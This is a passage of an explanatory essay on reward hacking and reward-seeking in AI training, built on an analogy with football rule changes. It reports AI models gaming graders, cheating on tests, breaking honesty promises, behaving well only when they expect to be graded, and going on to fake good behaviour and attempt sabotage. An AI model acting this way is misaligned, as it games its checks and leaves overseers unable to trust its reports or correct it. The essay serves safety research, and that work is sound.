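The rates for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least.

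The table shows that a capable agent can have a low cheating rate. The rate can also vary widely within a company, since Google's two models are almost 55 points apart. With so few repeats, 0.8% probably amounts to a handful of runs at most, so the order of the best models may not mean much.

The table compares different models at one time, so it doesn't show convergence. Showing that would require testing successive models from the same developer on the same private scenarios. The table also can't show why the best models did well. Their developers may have closed loopholes in training or trained directly against cheating, or the models may behave better when they suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues describe an example of the last possibility, in which GPT-5.5 had to choose between a style that the grader preferred and one that users preferred. It treated the contrast as a test and submitted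 the version in the style users preferred.

### A habit that can outlive the patch

IFAB's patches changed how goalkeepers played and, after 1992, how they trained, but goalkeepers still wanted to win. A patch to a reward can change a model's goals as well as its behavior, because training on the new score alters the policy itself. The worry is that the model will learn a general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, instead of learning the intended task.

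Researchers call this reward-seeking, which differs from reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could rig its code to pass the tests but decides not to because a grader would probably catch it. The model has done nothing wrong, so there is no exploit to patch, but its good behaviour depends on the grader. A goalkeeper who watches the referee's hand and throws the ball out with a second to spare is in a similar position. The similarity ends there, because the eight-second limit didn't teach him to please officials in everything he does, and he can't be copied and distributed to millions of users.

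Højmark and colleagues devised a way to measure the habit. An obedient model and a reward-seeking one act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers had to separate the two. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were swapped. The measure is

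how often the first copy uses the first style − how often the second copy uses it.

A large positive difference means that the model follows the grader. Describing only the grader's wishes would not have been enough, because a model that wants to please users might assume that users want the same thing. In early trials, for example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

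The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. They then applied it to checkpoints of o3 from before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints favored the grader more than earlier ones did, while preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

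In the most striking test, the model promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who preferred honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
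| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished had little effect. Its behavior changed drastically when it learned that the grader wanted honesty.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. After gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, learned to reward-hack, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

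These results have limits. None of the o3 checkpoints had been through safety training, the upward trend varied from test to test, and the documents could have favoured one authority in a way the researchers missed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. That was one person's course project, but the code and data are public. Olmo may have had too little of this training for the habit to form, or the habit may depend on details of o3's training that nobody outside OpenAI can check.

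Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the habit to grow. It describes mathematically the pressures that make a trait more common during training, and the researchers tested this framework on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

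For example, suppose a model gets 10,000 attempts, spread evenly over 10 kinds of task that each have their own trick. Each trick is practiced in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 kinds of task, each trick is practiced in only 10, but the habit of asking what the grader checks is useful in all 10,000 attempts either way. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at the start.

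This complicates patching, because the usual fix for a model that has learned the wrong lesson is to train it on more varied examples. Højmark and colleagues add that those examples may give training nothing to correct. A model that predicts the grader correctly gets full marks, so training never penalises its reason for behaving well. A patch might teach it only that this grader now checks for this exploit.

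In Anthropic's November 2025 study, led by Monte MacDiarmid, researchers told a model about ways to cheat, through documents or prompts, and then trained it on real programming environments from Anthropic's own training in which those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to fake good behaviour, go along with malicious requests and attempt sabotage, none of which the training had rewarded. Safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study that also found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

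It is uncertain whether reward-seeking will become common. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats it as one of several motives that training might favour and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent, though increasingly like the behaviour such motives would produce. Football is still least reassuring on this point, because IFAB could assume that the players who faced its next patch would want the same things as before.

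### Patch, repair or judge

Some good evidence supports developers who keep patching and monitor the results. AlphaEvolve's users got publishable mathematics this way, and the best agents in Gray Swan's tests rarely cheat. MacDiarmid's team also found that when they prevented the model from cheating, the wider misbehaviour didn't develop. This favours finding loopholes before training has rewarded the model many times for exploiting them.

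The main objection to patches is that they address behaviour but may not remove the underlying habit. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call ad-hoc patches insufficient in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They argue that every practical score reduces a complicated aim to a few measurable features, so a strong optimiser will keep finding cases where the score and the aim differ. AlphaEvolve is also a favourable case for patching because it improves programs, not the language models that write them, so a restarted experiment carries over no habits from the last one. A model trained through repeated patches can carry its habits from one round to the next.

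A second approach is to repair the environment or the incentive so that cheating is impossible or not worth the trouble. This approach has the best record in football, where the 1912 boundary still holds. AlphaEvolve has a boundary too, because the system can't edit the function that scores it. But the program that redefined "length" didn't need to edit that function, because it changed what it submitted for scoring.

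In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the score is acceptable in this setting. A model that exploits it is then following instructions, so it has less reason to learn that it should defy its developers to earn reward. Similarly, a goalkeeper who picked up a back-pass before 1992 was not defying anyone, because the Law allowed it. Inoculation prompting worked well in MacDiarmid's study, but Højmark and colleagues consider it only a partial remedy, citing later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour.

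Even if a repaired reward matches exactly what the developer wants, training can't separate an obedient model from a reward-seeking one, because both earn the same score. They behave differently only when they work without a grader or with a worse one.

The remaining option is to grade by purpose, as referees do under the trick clause. A developer writes down principles, and a person or a second model judges whether the work respects them. As in football, the advantage is that nobody has to foresee the exploit. A judge who knows that the aim is to solve a problem can reject a redefined list even if no rule mentions lists.

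But a judging model is also a proxy. Wang and colleagues point out that it passes on its own blind spots and biases, and that a model in training can learn to exploit them. The judge may give a sound proof and a fabricated argument the same mark if it can't tell them apart. The judge and the model may also adapt to each other in a way that makes the blind spots permanent. A referee rarely sees a contrived back-pass and can discuss it with colleagues afterwards, whereas a judging model may have to assess millions of attempts, and training reinforces whichever ones get past it.

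The o3 results support both sides of this argument. A late checkpoint that believed the grader valued honesty broke its promise only 9% of the time, so rewarding the right purpose can have a large effect. But its honesty depended on what it believed about the grader, and a model like that may stop being honest when it thinks nobody is grading.

Repairing the environment is the best first choice where the designer can do it, because it doesn't rely on detecting anything. Where that fails, designers could borrow football's most durable combination, a fixed rule for common cases backed by a standard for unusual ones. In training, that would mean automatic tests for known exploits and a judge for the rest.

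Reward-seeking calls for a regular check on whether a model still behaves well when its beliefs about the grader change, which football never needed. The method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could serve as this check, and it doesn't require a list of exploits. Developers would have to keep the results out of training, because otherwise a model could learn to pass the check while still seeking reward.
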